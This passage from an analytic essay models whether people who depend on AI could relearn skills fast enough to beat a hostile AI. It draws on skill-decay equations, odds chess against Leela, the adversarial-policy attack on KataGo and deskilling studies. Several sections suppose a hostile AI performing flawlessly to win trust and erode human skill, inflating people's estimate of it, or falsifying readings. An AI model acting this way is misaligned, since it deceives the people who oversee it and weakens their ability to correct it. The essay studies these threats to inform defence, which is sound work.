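If the contested range runs from a 3:1 human lead to a 3:1 AI lead, the AI's relative strength has to grow ninefold to cross it. Ninefold growth takes 3.17 doublings. The crossing therefore lasts about 13 months if the AI's relative strength doubles every four months, and about 3.2 years if it doubles every year. The exponent matters as much as the pace:

| m | Lead that gives a 90% chance | Growth needed to cross the range | Time if strength doubles every 4 months | Time if strength doubles every year |
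|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:1 | 81-fold | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 3:1 | 9-fold | 13 months | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 1.7:1 | 3-fold | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 1.3:1 | 1.7-fold | 3 months | 0.8 years |

The difference formula shortens the later part of the period. If people stay at 100 and k is 0.02, their chance drops below 10 percent when the AI's lead reaches 2.1:1, instead of 3:1. With the faster doubling, that would happen a little over four months after parity, rather than six.

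These periods describe how long the most dangerous AI in the world stays within reach of human resistance. Completion time applies to a single attack and might be only days, so a conflict can begin and end years before AI leaves the contested range. Over the six weeks that the dispatchers in the earlier example need to relearn their job, an AI that doubles in relative strength every four months grows by about 27 percent, and one that doubles every year grows by about 8 percent. Neither change would make an even contest hopeless. But if AI began to improve itself so fast that its relative strength doubled every two weeks, it would cross the whole range in a little over six weeks, about as long as the dispatchers need.

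The pace that matters is how fast the AI's strength grows relative to people's. If the AI's strength doubles every four months and people's defences double every year, the AI's lead doubles every six months and the crossing takes 19 months. Defences might grow that fast if people have trustworthy AI systems of their own. Better defences can therefore lengthen the time in which relearning is useful, even if they never catch up.

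The longer relearning takes, the earlier it has to begin. Suppose it takes eight months and people start at parity with the AI. With the faster doubling, the AI reaches a 3:1 lead after little more than six months, before people finish. With yearly doubling, the AI takes 19 months to reach that lead, so people finish 11 months before it does. If relearning takes longer than the entire shift from a 3:1 human lead to a 3:1 AI lead, people have to start while they still lead by more than 3:1, when the danger may seem remote.

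### Equations for losing and regaining skill

How long relearning takes depends on how far skill has fallen, and *The enrichment paradox* offers a model of both. It follows two quantities. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning, and α sets its speed. People learn faster when they already have some skill to build on (H), when they have room to improve (1 − H) and when they do more of the work themselves (1 − D). The small number ε is the capacity to relearn that remains when skill is gone, provided by things like manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships. The second part describes forgetting, and β sets its speed. When people delegate everything, they learn nothing and forget at the full rate.

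Delegation changes according to a second equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy others, so the average level of delegation around them, D̄, raises their own, with a strength set by δ. The factors D and 1 − D slow the change when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

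The two equations form a feedback loop in which people give more work to a better AI, lose skill because they practice less, and give it still more work as the gap widens. In simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80. It ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90, and 0.045 when K is 0.95. The steepest fall comes near K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

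The 0.85 threshold is less certain than it looks. In the equations themselves, the high-skill outcome remains stable until K reaches 1, not 0.85. Below 1, complete dependence is also stable, so the result depends partly on where people begin. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work, and random variation then pushes some of them over the boundary between the two outcomes. Other parameter values move the threshold to between 0.82 and 0.92, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis that follows from the model. The paper estimates K by dividing AI test scores by experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023 and several later models at 0.94 or more. By that measure, AI passed the threshold years ago, but test scores may overstate what AI can do in a job.

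When K is 0.9 and the AI never fails, average skill in the model settles at 0.127. When the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settles at 0.346, because each failure makes people practise. A hostile AI waiting for a good moment to act would therefore have a reason to work flawlessly until then, since that would earn people's trust and wear down the skills they need against it.

### Solving for recovery time

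Once people stop delegating, D is zero, the forgetting term disappears, and ordinary calculus gives the time to climb from skill H₀ to skill H₁:

t = ln[ (H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε)) ] / (α(1 + ε))

The paper's recovery times of 28 and almost 78 time units come from setting ε to 0.25 and 0.01, respectively. Both are within half a percent of the time calculated for a climb from 0.01 to 0.5 with α = 0.05, so the difference is due to ε alone.

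Retained skill matters in a similar way. With ε at 0.01, reaching a skill level of 0.8 takes 82 time units from 0.05, about 2.3 times as long as the 35 it takes from 0.4. This ratio doesn't depend on α, but it falls to 1.8 with ε at 0.25, so good manuals and training programmes partly make up for lost practice.

The formula also shows how much regular practice speeds recovery. In the paper's simulations with K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. This 92 percent increase shortens recovery to 0.8 only from about 59 time units to 43. With 40 percent of tasks done without AI, average skill stays at 0.528 and recovery takes 25 time units. These times are simplified because they treat the average person as typical.

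The same formula contradicts the paper's most pessimistic claim. According to the supplement, skill would take about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to 0.5 with all AI removed, and according to the main text, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. The equation gives about 92 units for the same rise in skill. The larger figure seems to come from applying the very slow initial rate to the whole recovery, although learning in this model speeds up as skill returns. Recovery is impossible only if ε is exactly zero and nobody has any skill left, or if people keep delegating everything.

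Recovery from near zero is also slow because the model assumes that learning speeds up in proportion to existing skill. That assumption is reasonable for someone who must learn algebra before calculus, but less clearly so for a dispatcher whose company can hire a retired colleague or borrow an instructor from a neighbouring utility. If the model instead added a fixed amount of learning for each week of instruction, recovery would not be slower at the start.

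The model's numbers also rest on little evidence. The paper sets the forgetting rate in four fields, from school mathematics to flying, by fitting one parameter to one observed decline in each. Such a fit cannot fail, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves no data to test the model. The exception is a comparison with school mathematics scores from 15 countries, where the model matches 102 data points with three parameters. But that comparison uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and scores may have fallen for other reasons.

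A more important limitation for the relearning window is that the four calibrations measure β, the speed of forgetting, but not α, the speed of relearning. The simulations use α = 0.05, but the fit to school scores gives 0.013, at which every recovery would take almost four times as many time units. The length of a time unit is also undefined in the model, and the calibrations use sessions in one field, weeks in another and months in two. The 78 units would be a year and a half if a unit is a week, or six and a half years if it is a month.

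### Two stable outcomes and the line between them

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse the same loop with different equations and prove more about it. In the letters already used, their model is

dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − ΔDH]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²]

In the first equation, people learn from their mistakes when they work on their own, and Δ sets how fast they lose skill when they delegate. In the second, people delegate more when their own error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, with error measured as the squared distance from perfect skill. κ sets how quickly they adjust.

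If people kept their delegation fixed, each level of delegation would lead to only one long-run level of skill. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of the work ends at a skill of 0.67, and someone who always delegates half ends at 0.33. When people adjust delegation to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill without delegation and complete delegation with no skill. People who come close to either outcome move the rest of the way to it.

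A *saddle point*, a balance that few ever reach, lies between them. It resembles a mountain pass, where a ball rolling exactly along the ridge would come to rest, but any push to the side would send it down into one valley or the other. At the saddle, human skill equals the AI's, so people have no reason to change how much they delegate, and they practise just enough to make up for what they forget. The paths that lead into the saddle form a line across the map of all combinations of skill and delegation. This line separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none, so two control rooms that differ slightly at first can end up with very different levels of skill.

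A better AI moves this line. People whose skill is 0.6 delegate less over time if the AI's skill, K, is 0.5, but more if it is 0.8. More delegation means less practice, which lowers skill and leads to more delegation. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising K can never raise a person's later skill or lower their later delegation, so the region that leads to no skill never shrinks. With Δ = 2, people at the saddle delegate 33 percent of their work when K is 0.5, 11 percent when it is 0.8 and 5 percent when it is 0.9. For any starting point with some delegation and less than perfect skill, a sufficiently capable AI puts people on the side of the line that leads to no skill.

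If K rises over time, the line can also move past people who started on the safe side of it. They may not notice, because using AI improves results at first, and a better AI can extend that period. A company could see its performance rising and conclude that its arrangement works. The low-skill region also grows when people overestimate the AI, which suggests another way for a hostile system to prepare an attack without doing anything openly hostile.

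Companies can push the line back by making delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi show that a penalty on each delegated task works like a reduction in the AI's skill. With a penalty of 0.05, measured on the same scale as errors, people delegate as much work to an AI with skill 0.8 as they would to one with skill 0.7 and no added penalty.

Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as a study of qualitative patterns and do not fit it to real people. Like the first model, it has two stable outcomes, but this agreement is only mild evidence for them because both models assume the same loop and multiply learning by existing skill. Without delegation, reaching a skill level of 0.8 takes 1.6 times as long from 0.05 as from 0.4 in Huang and Vishnoi's model, compared with 2.3 times in the first. The ratio is smaller in their model because learners slow down more near mastery, when they have few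 mistakes left to learn from, and this lengthens both climbs.

In both models, people with any skill recover fully once they stop delegating, so the trap exists only while they use AI. This matters for the power company, which has cut off its old system and may want to connect a replacement. Under the first model, with α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, staff who give half the work to the replacement never get above a skill of 0.41. To regain 0.8, they can delegate at most a quarter. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with Δ = 2, the limit is a ninth. A replacement that keeps the power on during the emergency could therefore prevent staff from regaining the skill they need to work without it.

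### Running the race

The skill models have no opponent, and the contest formula has no learning. Joining them takes some strong assumptions. Suppose people's strength is proportional to their skill, m is 2, one time unit is a week, and the two sides fight on the day the staff regain a skill of 0.8. Staff who kept a skill of 0.4 need 35 weeks, or about eight months. Those who kept 0.05 need 82 weeks, or 19 months. People's chance of winning then depends on how strong the AI was when relearning began and how fast it grew in the meantime:

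| Balance at the start, if people's skill were 0.8 | AI's strength doubles | Chance after relearning from 0.4 | Chance after relearning from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lead 3:1 | every 4 months | 35% | 1% |
| People lead 3:1 | every year | 78% | 50% |
| Parity | every 4 months | 6% | 0.1% |
| Parity | every year | 28% | 10% |

When people start with the 3:1 lead, the shorter climb adds about 34 percentage points against the fast-growing AI and 28 against the slower one. When they start at parity, it adds fewer than six points against the faster AI and 18 against the slower one. Starting late therefore loses much of the advantage of learning quickly, especially when AI progress is rapid. To finish a 19-month climb before a 13-month crossing ends, people would have to begin about six months before the crossing starts, when a fully skilled workforce would still lead by about 9:1.

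People gain ground on the AI only while their skill grows by a larger percentage each week than its strength does. Staff who start from 0.05 gain ground at first, because small amounts of skill can double quickly. Against an AI that doubles every four months, they start losing ground once their skill passes about 0.24, and their relative position never improves by more than 30 percent. If the AI doubles yearly, they gain until about 0.74 and improve their position more than fivefold. Staff who start from 0.4 are eight times as strong on the first day as those who start from 0.05, but they lose ground from the first week against the AI that doubles every four months.

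Assuming that strength is proportional to skill exaggerates all these effects. If manual skill accounts for only a fifth of people's strength, as in the earlier example, relearning has much less effect, and equipment or trustworthy AI systems may matter more.

An opponent would also have no reason to wait until the staff were ready. If it strikes on the first day, when fully skilled people would lead 3:1, staff with a skill of 0.4 have a 69 percent chance of winning and staff with 0.05 have about 3 percent. Their fallback capacity decides the result, and relearning speed matters only if that capacity lets them hold out long enough to begin relearning.

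## Games between people and superhuman programs

Chess and Go players have played many thousands of recorded games against much stronger programs. In games without a handicap, the programs win almost every time, as the either-or argument predicts. Games in which the program starts with fewer pieces, or has a weakness its opponent knows how to exploit, test the argument better.

### What a rating gap means

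Chess and Go players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The weaker side can therefore expect about nine points from 100 games at the first gap and one at the second. The Elo formula is a difference-form contest success function with ratings in place of strengths.

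Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had an Elo rating of about 4500 even with a fairly small amount of search. The best human's rating was 3845. Under the Elo formula, the best human could expect to score about two points in 100 games against KataGo.

When the gap is this large, relearning makes almost no difference to the results. Against a chess program rated 3600, a player rated 2400 could expect to score one point in a thousand games, and a player rated 2000 one point in ten thousand. A player who relearned enough to climb from 2000 to 2400 would still lose nearly every game.

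### Chess against a program that gives up a piece

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program. Its supporters have trained versions that start the game without one of their pieces, which chess players call giving odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on home computers, and players can challenge them on the website Lichess.

The special training matters because the best move against a perfect opponent is often a poor choice for a side that is already losing. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player also gains nothing from an opponent who favours rock. The odds versions look for positions that people misplay and avoid even exchanges. Kaufman (2025) says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.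 People who beat the odds versions tend to simplify the position until the extra piece decides the game.

The strictest test in which the humans had plenty of thinking time took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the program started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved at blitz speed. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 percent of the points against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so the program played at a rating of about 2321, roughly the level of a strong national master. It may have played better, because most of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings. Another chess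 program graded the humans' moves and found that nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

Kaufman used these and other games to estimate the rating at which a person would break even in slow games. The table shows those estimates alongside results from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

| Handicap | Rating needed to break even in slow games | Blitz results of strong players |
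|---|---|---|
| A knight | about 2600, a strong grandmaster | Fabiano Caruana lost 8.5–0.5, Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 |
| A rook | about 2400, an international master | Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 |
| Two knights | about 2000 | Kacper Drozdowski won test games |
| A queen for a knight | no estimate | Jeffery Xiong won 20–14 |

The weaker the human, the more material the program has to give up. The figure for two knights is the least certain, since only five slow games bear on it and the program did worse in them than the estimate implies. The figure for one knight also rests on few slow games. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move when he played the program in January 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin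 vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). That is better than a player rated below 2600 should do if the later estimate is right, though the program may have improved between the match and the estimate.

### What thinking time is worth

Thinking time affects the results more than whether the program gives up a knight or a rook. Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost to the program playing without a knight, in a game with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. At about the same speed, the program played 59 games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which Leela Chess Zero converts to a rating of 2909. That is about 600 points higher than the 2321 from the slower games in Jerusalem. With a gap that size, a player who breaks even in slow games could expect to score about three points in 100 games of blitz. The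 600 points are a rough figure because the two groups of opponents differed greatly in strength.

Results for individual players follow the same pattern, with one exception. In December 2024, Awonder Liang played 14 games against the program, which started without a knight. He lost six and drew four of the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds. He won one and drew three of the other four, which came from a match scheduled to start at a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds, according to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The exception is grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who lost 14 of 18 games with the same handicap even at 15 minutes plus ten seconds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

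The queen-for-knight result in the table comes from a public challenge in March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes and no added time, the program scored over 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave winners over a minute on top of the original three. The program's performance fell by more than a hundred points. Practice explains part of the drop, because most of the slower games came after the faster ones.

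Even then only Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, won the prize. Xiong had a losing record on the first day and credited the win to earlier practice in one-minute games against the version that plays without a queen. Odds games produce positions that don't arise in ordinary chess, and even one of the world's best players had to learn how to use the advantage.

### How much skill matters when the program gives odds

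Suppose a player once rated 2400 has slipped to 2000 through lack of practice. In slow games against the program playing without a rook, the Elo formula gives this player an expected score of 9 percent. Returning to 2400 would raise it to 50 percent. On a level board, the same 400 points would make almost no difference. They would also make little difference if the program gave up so much that it played like someone rated 1200, because the player would score 99 percent before relearning and 99.9 percent after.

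In this range, either side can win at chess, which contradicts the claim that the more capable side always wins. The formula fits only roughly, because the program often allows early draws by repetition and weaker players accept them, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In a conflict with a hostile AI, people would start with some advantages, such as control of the power stations that its servers depend on. If people lost skills, they could still have those advantages but find them insufficient, just as an extra rook is no longer enough for the player whose rating slipped to 2000.

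The handicap that people need also grows as the program improves. In March 2024, David Navara beat an early version, which played without a knight. Nine months later Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to a specially trained version with the same handicap. In the games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara took 75 percent of the points and Liang 20 percent. That is a difference of about 430 points by the Elo formula, although the estimate is based on only 16 games.

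### The defeat of KataGo

Knowing a stronger player's weakness can help a weaker player win, just as extra pieces can. Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule, they trained the adversary further and it learned a better one.

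In the second attack, the adversary places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and a novice on the research team beat it.

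Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned the attack. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Pelrine said the method is "not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media.

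Finding the weakness was much harder. People had played and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. The computer search that found it took about a million games and the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor, or 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. People who hoped to defeat a hostile AI this way would need similar resources and a copy of the AI to practise on. Its developer might have one, unless the AI had since changed itself.

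Human skill still mattered after the search. Without further training, the adversary won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same idea, and other people used it against several more programs. A person who understands the trap can adapt it to a new opponent. That person must also play well enough to hold the rest of the board while setting the trap, so an expert whose Go had faded might understand it but be unable to set it.

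### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. After the adversary trained further against the repaired version, its win rate rose to 47 percent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

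- **Training on known traps.** A new adversary beat KataGo's version of December 2023 in 91 percent of games, at a setting still above human level, by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger ring to win 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, which searched far more deeply.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, which it had not trained against, still won 42 percent of games when the program searched deeply.
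- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games.

Human experts could carry out several of the new attacks too. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, shows a game in which Pelrine beat KataGo with the two-stone trick.

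The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round contest, but only 4 percent when that program searched more deeply. Training against any one known attack also took much less work than finding it. A weakness is therefore most useful before the stronger side can repair it, and people who need months to relearn the underlying skill may be too late. The same results also count against relying on AI for protection, because a hostile AI could search for weaknesses in the defending system in the same way.

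### When the stronger side can change the board

Leela cannot regain its missing rook, and KataGo does not learn between games unless its developer retrains it. A hostile AI might cut the telephones that the power company's dispatchers depend on, study a failed attack before trying another, or wait to attack until people had lost their advantages. But people could also do things that the rules of chess forbid. One of the first things a company would try is unplugging the AI's computers, whereas Caruana could not win by unplugging Kaufman's.

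Chess and Go players also see the whole board, whereas the dispatchers, given falsified meter readings, would not see the true state of their system. At first they might not even know that they had an opponent. An AI could also be unaware of a paper manual or a retired engineer. Games in which both sides see everything can't show how much missing information would affect either side.

The value of thinking time is the hardest result to apply to a far more capable AI. In Jerusalem the extra time went almost entirely to the humans, and the program was no stronger at the end of a game than at the start. An AI that improves for weeks while people relearn would also gain from the delay. Something similar may have happened in Benjamin's match, when Kaufman let the program search 50% more positions after the first three games. The program had lost two of those games and drawn one. It then won one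 and drew four, though Kaufman said this could be a coincidence.

Losing a game also does little harm. Xiong could lose on the first day of the challenge and come back with a better idea of how to play. A power company might not get another chance after losing its first contest with a hostile AI, so it would have to get that practice beforehand.

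## Studies of people whose automated help is taken away

How soon the power company's staff can run the grid again depends on how much skill they have lost and how quickly they can relearn it. Researchers have often measured how much skill people lose and how fast it fades without practice, but they have seldom measured how fast people regain it, so the mathematical models use an assumed value for that speed.

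### A few minutes with an assistant

The best-controlled studies of AI use are also the shortest. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials. In the first, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could ask an assistant based on GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The assistant had been given the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 percent, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74 percent. The AI group also skipped 20 percent of the problems, compared with 11 percent for the other group, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

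Part of that gap is probably an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help weak participants reach three. Exclusions removed 3 percent of the AI group and 26 percent of the other group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that 667 people took before any help began. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent.

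How people use the help seems to matter a lot. In the second trial, participants who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that hold back answers can prevent losses, but earlier experiments had not shown that they leave people better off than having no AI.

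Bastani and colleagues tested a longer exposure in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). According to *The enrichment paradox*, high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions and then scored 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Fifteen minutes with an assistant can't erase what an adult knows about fractions. The group without the assistant may have done better because they had just practised on a dozen problems, or because people used to instant answers had lost patience. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Their results are therefore more relevant to how well people manage without help in the first minutes of an emergency than to how fast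 they relearn skills.

### Doctors and pilots

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before the system was introduced and the rest from the three months after. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower.

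The drop is large for such a short period, but the comparison was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of it. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* adds that the researchers did not check whether individual doctors had got worse. The doctors kept using AI in other examinations throughout the second period, so the study could not show whether their skill would have returned if they had stopped.

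Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

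Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their data allow for a small lasting loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish figure, if the two measures of detection are comparable. However, AI did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they had no lost skill to recover. The examinations after AI was removed also took place an average of four to six months later than those with AI, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks would hardly show. At best, the study suggests that this skill returns within months.

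Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in doctors' unassisted detection over three years of AI use. But doctors gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Dispatching power is closer to navigating than to steering, so the power company's staff may lose the skills they most need. But the study did not measure how good the pilots had once been, or how much practice would have restored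 their navigation skills.

### How fast unused skills fade

Far more evidence comes from people who learned something and then stopped doing it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training, enough to put an average trainee behind about nine-tenths of the original group. That estimate rests on only three results, and average losses were larger after one to two weeks (1.5 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because the studies used different tasks.

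Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on mental tasks, an average of 1.15 standard deviations, than on physical ones, where the average was 0.75. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. Most of these results came from laboratories, and skills that people learn for work may last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers training relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long people went without using the skill.

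A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results for skills that involve some physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

The same split appears within a single group in *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*. Its members learned to suture with the long instruments of keyhole surgery and then stopped practising. Their median results were:

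| | Before training | After training | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 611 seconds | 196 seconds | 289 seconds | 309 seconds |
| Errors score (lower is better) | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Overall quality score (lower is better) | 34 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

By these medians, after six months without practice they had lost 27 percent of the speed they had gained, 53 percent of the improvement in errors and 71 percent of the improvement in overall quality. A second group that kept practising at home maintained its performance or improved. An employer who checked only speed would seriously overestimate what people could still do.

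Some emergency skills fade sooner. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review for Australian regulators, reports that skill in managing airways and using defibrillators declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' practical skill at reviving newborns declined within two months.

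### Savings in relearning

A low score after a long break does not show how much work it will take to recover. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to measure this around 1880, by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and later timing how long he took to learn them again. He called the reduction *savings*. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write it as

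Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the original learning time and Lₜ is the time needed to relearn the same material to the same standard after a delay t. If a list first takes 100 minutes and later takes 60, savings are 40 percent.

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports that when Ebbinghaus relearned material, he saved 58 percent of his original learning time after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself and got similar results at every interval except the last, when he saved only 4 percent. Correcting for how his learning slowed during the experiment raises that to 14 percent. Two people in an earlier German replication saved 20 and 26 percent after 31 days.

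Practical skills can come back much faster than nonsense syllables, which are a hard case because they connect to nothing else a person knows. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification a year earlier and had barely practised since. The median time for 12 stitches had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and errors from 42 to 56. When the students repeated the task after about five minutes' rest, they were as fast as they had been after the course. Errors were still a median of five above the old level, and quality ratings had not fully recovered.

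Half an hour of practice undid a year's loss of speed. Part of that loss may not have been real, because the students had warmed up with six stitches before the original tests but not before the one a year later. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. Schildt and colleagues also note that the skill may have been easy to regain, and that experienced surgeons may differ from students.

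The closest laboratory parallel to the power company's control room is a naval simulation. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (2007), Arthur, Day and colleagues trained 192 people for about 17 hours to command a carrier battle group and brought them back after an eight-week break. Those who had spread their training over more days showed no loss on their first mission back, while those with a more compressed schedule did worse. By the third session after the break, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Everyone then retrained over two or four days, and the retraining schedule made no difference to the results.

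During the break, some trainees watched weekly videos of good and bad play, each about ten minutes long. The videos did not help them keep the skill they had practised, but those who watched did better on an unfamiliar mission. Only 22 of the 76 trainees who could choose whether to watch did so, even though the two best scores after the break would earn bonuses. If a company makes refresher training optional, most of its staff may skip it.

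Eight weeks is short compared with the eight years the power company's AI ran dispatch. Evidence on professionals who return after longer breaks is limited and contradictory. The Australian review cites one study in which health workers still had some of their skill between four months and two years after training. In another, trainee surgeons who had learned shoulder surgery on a simulator lost the skill completely within six months. Neither result shows how long retraining takes. US rules require a lapsed reactor operator to complete 40 supervised hours, but that is a regulatory minimum and may be more or less than an operator needs.

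### Skills that people never learned

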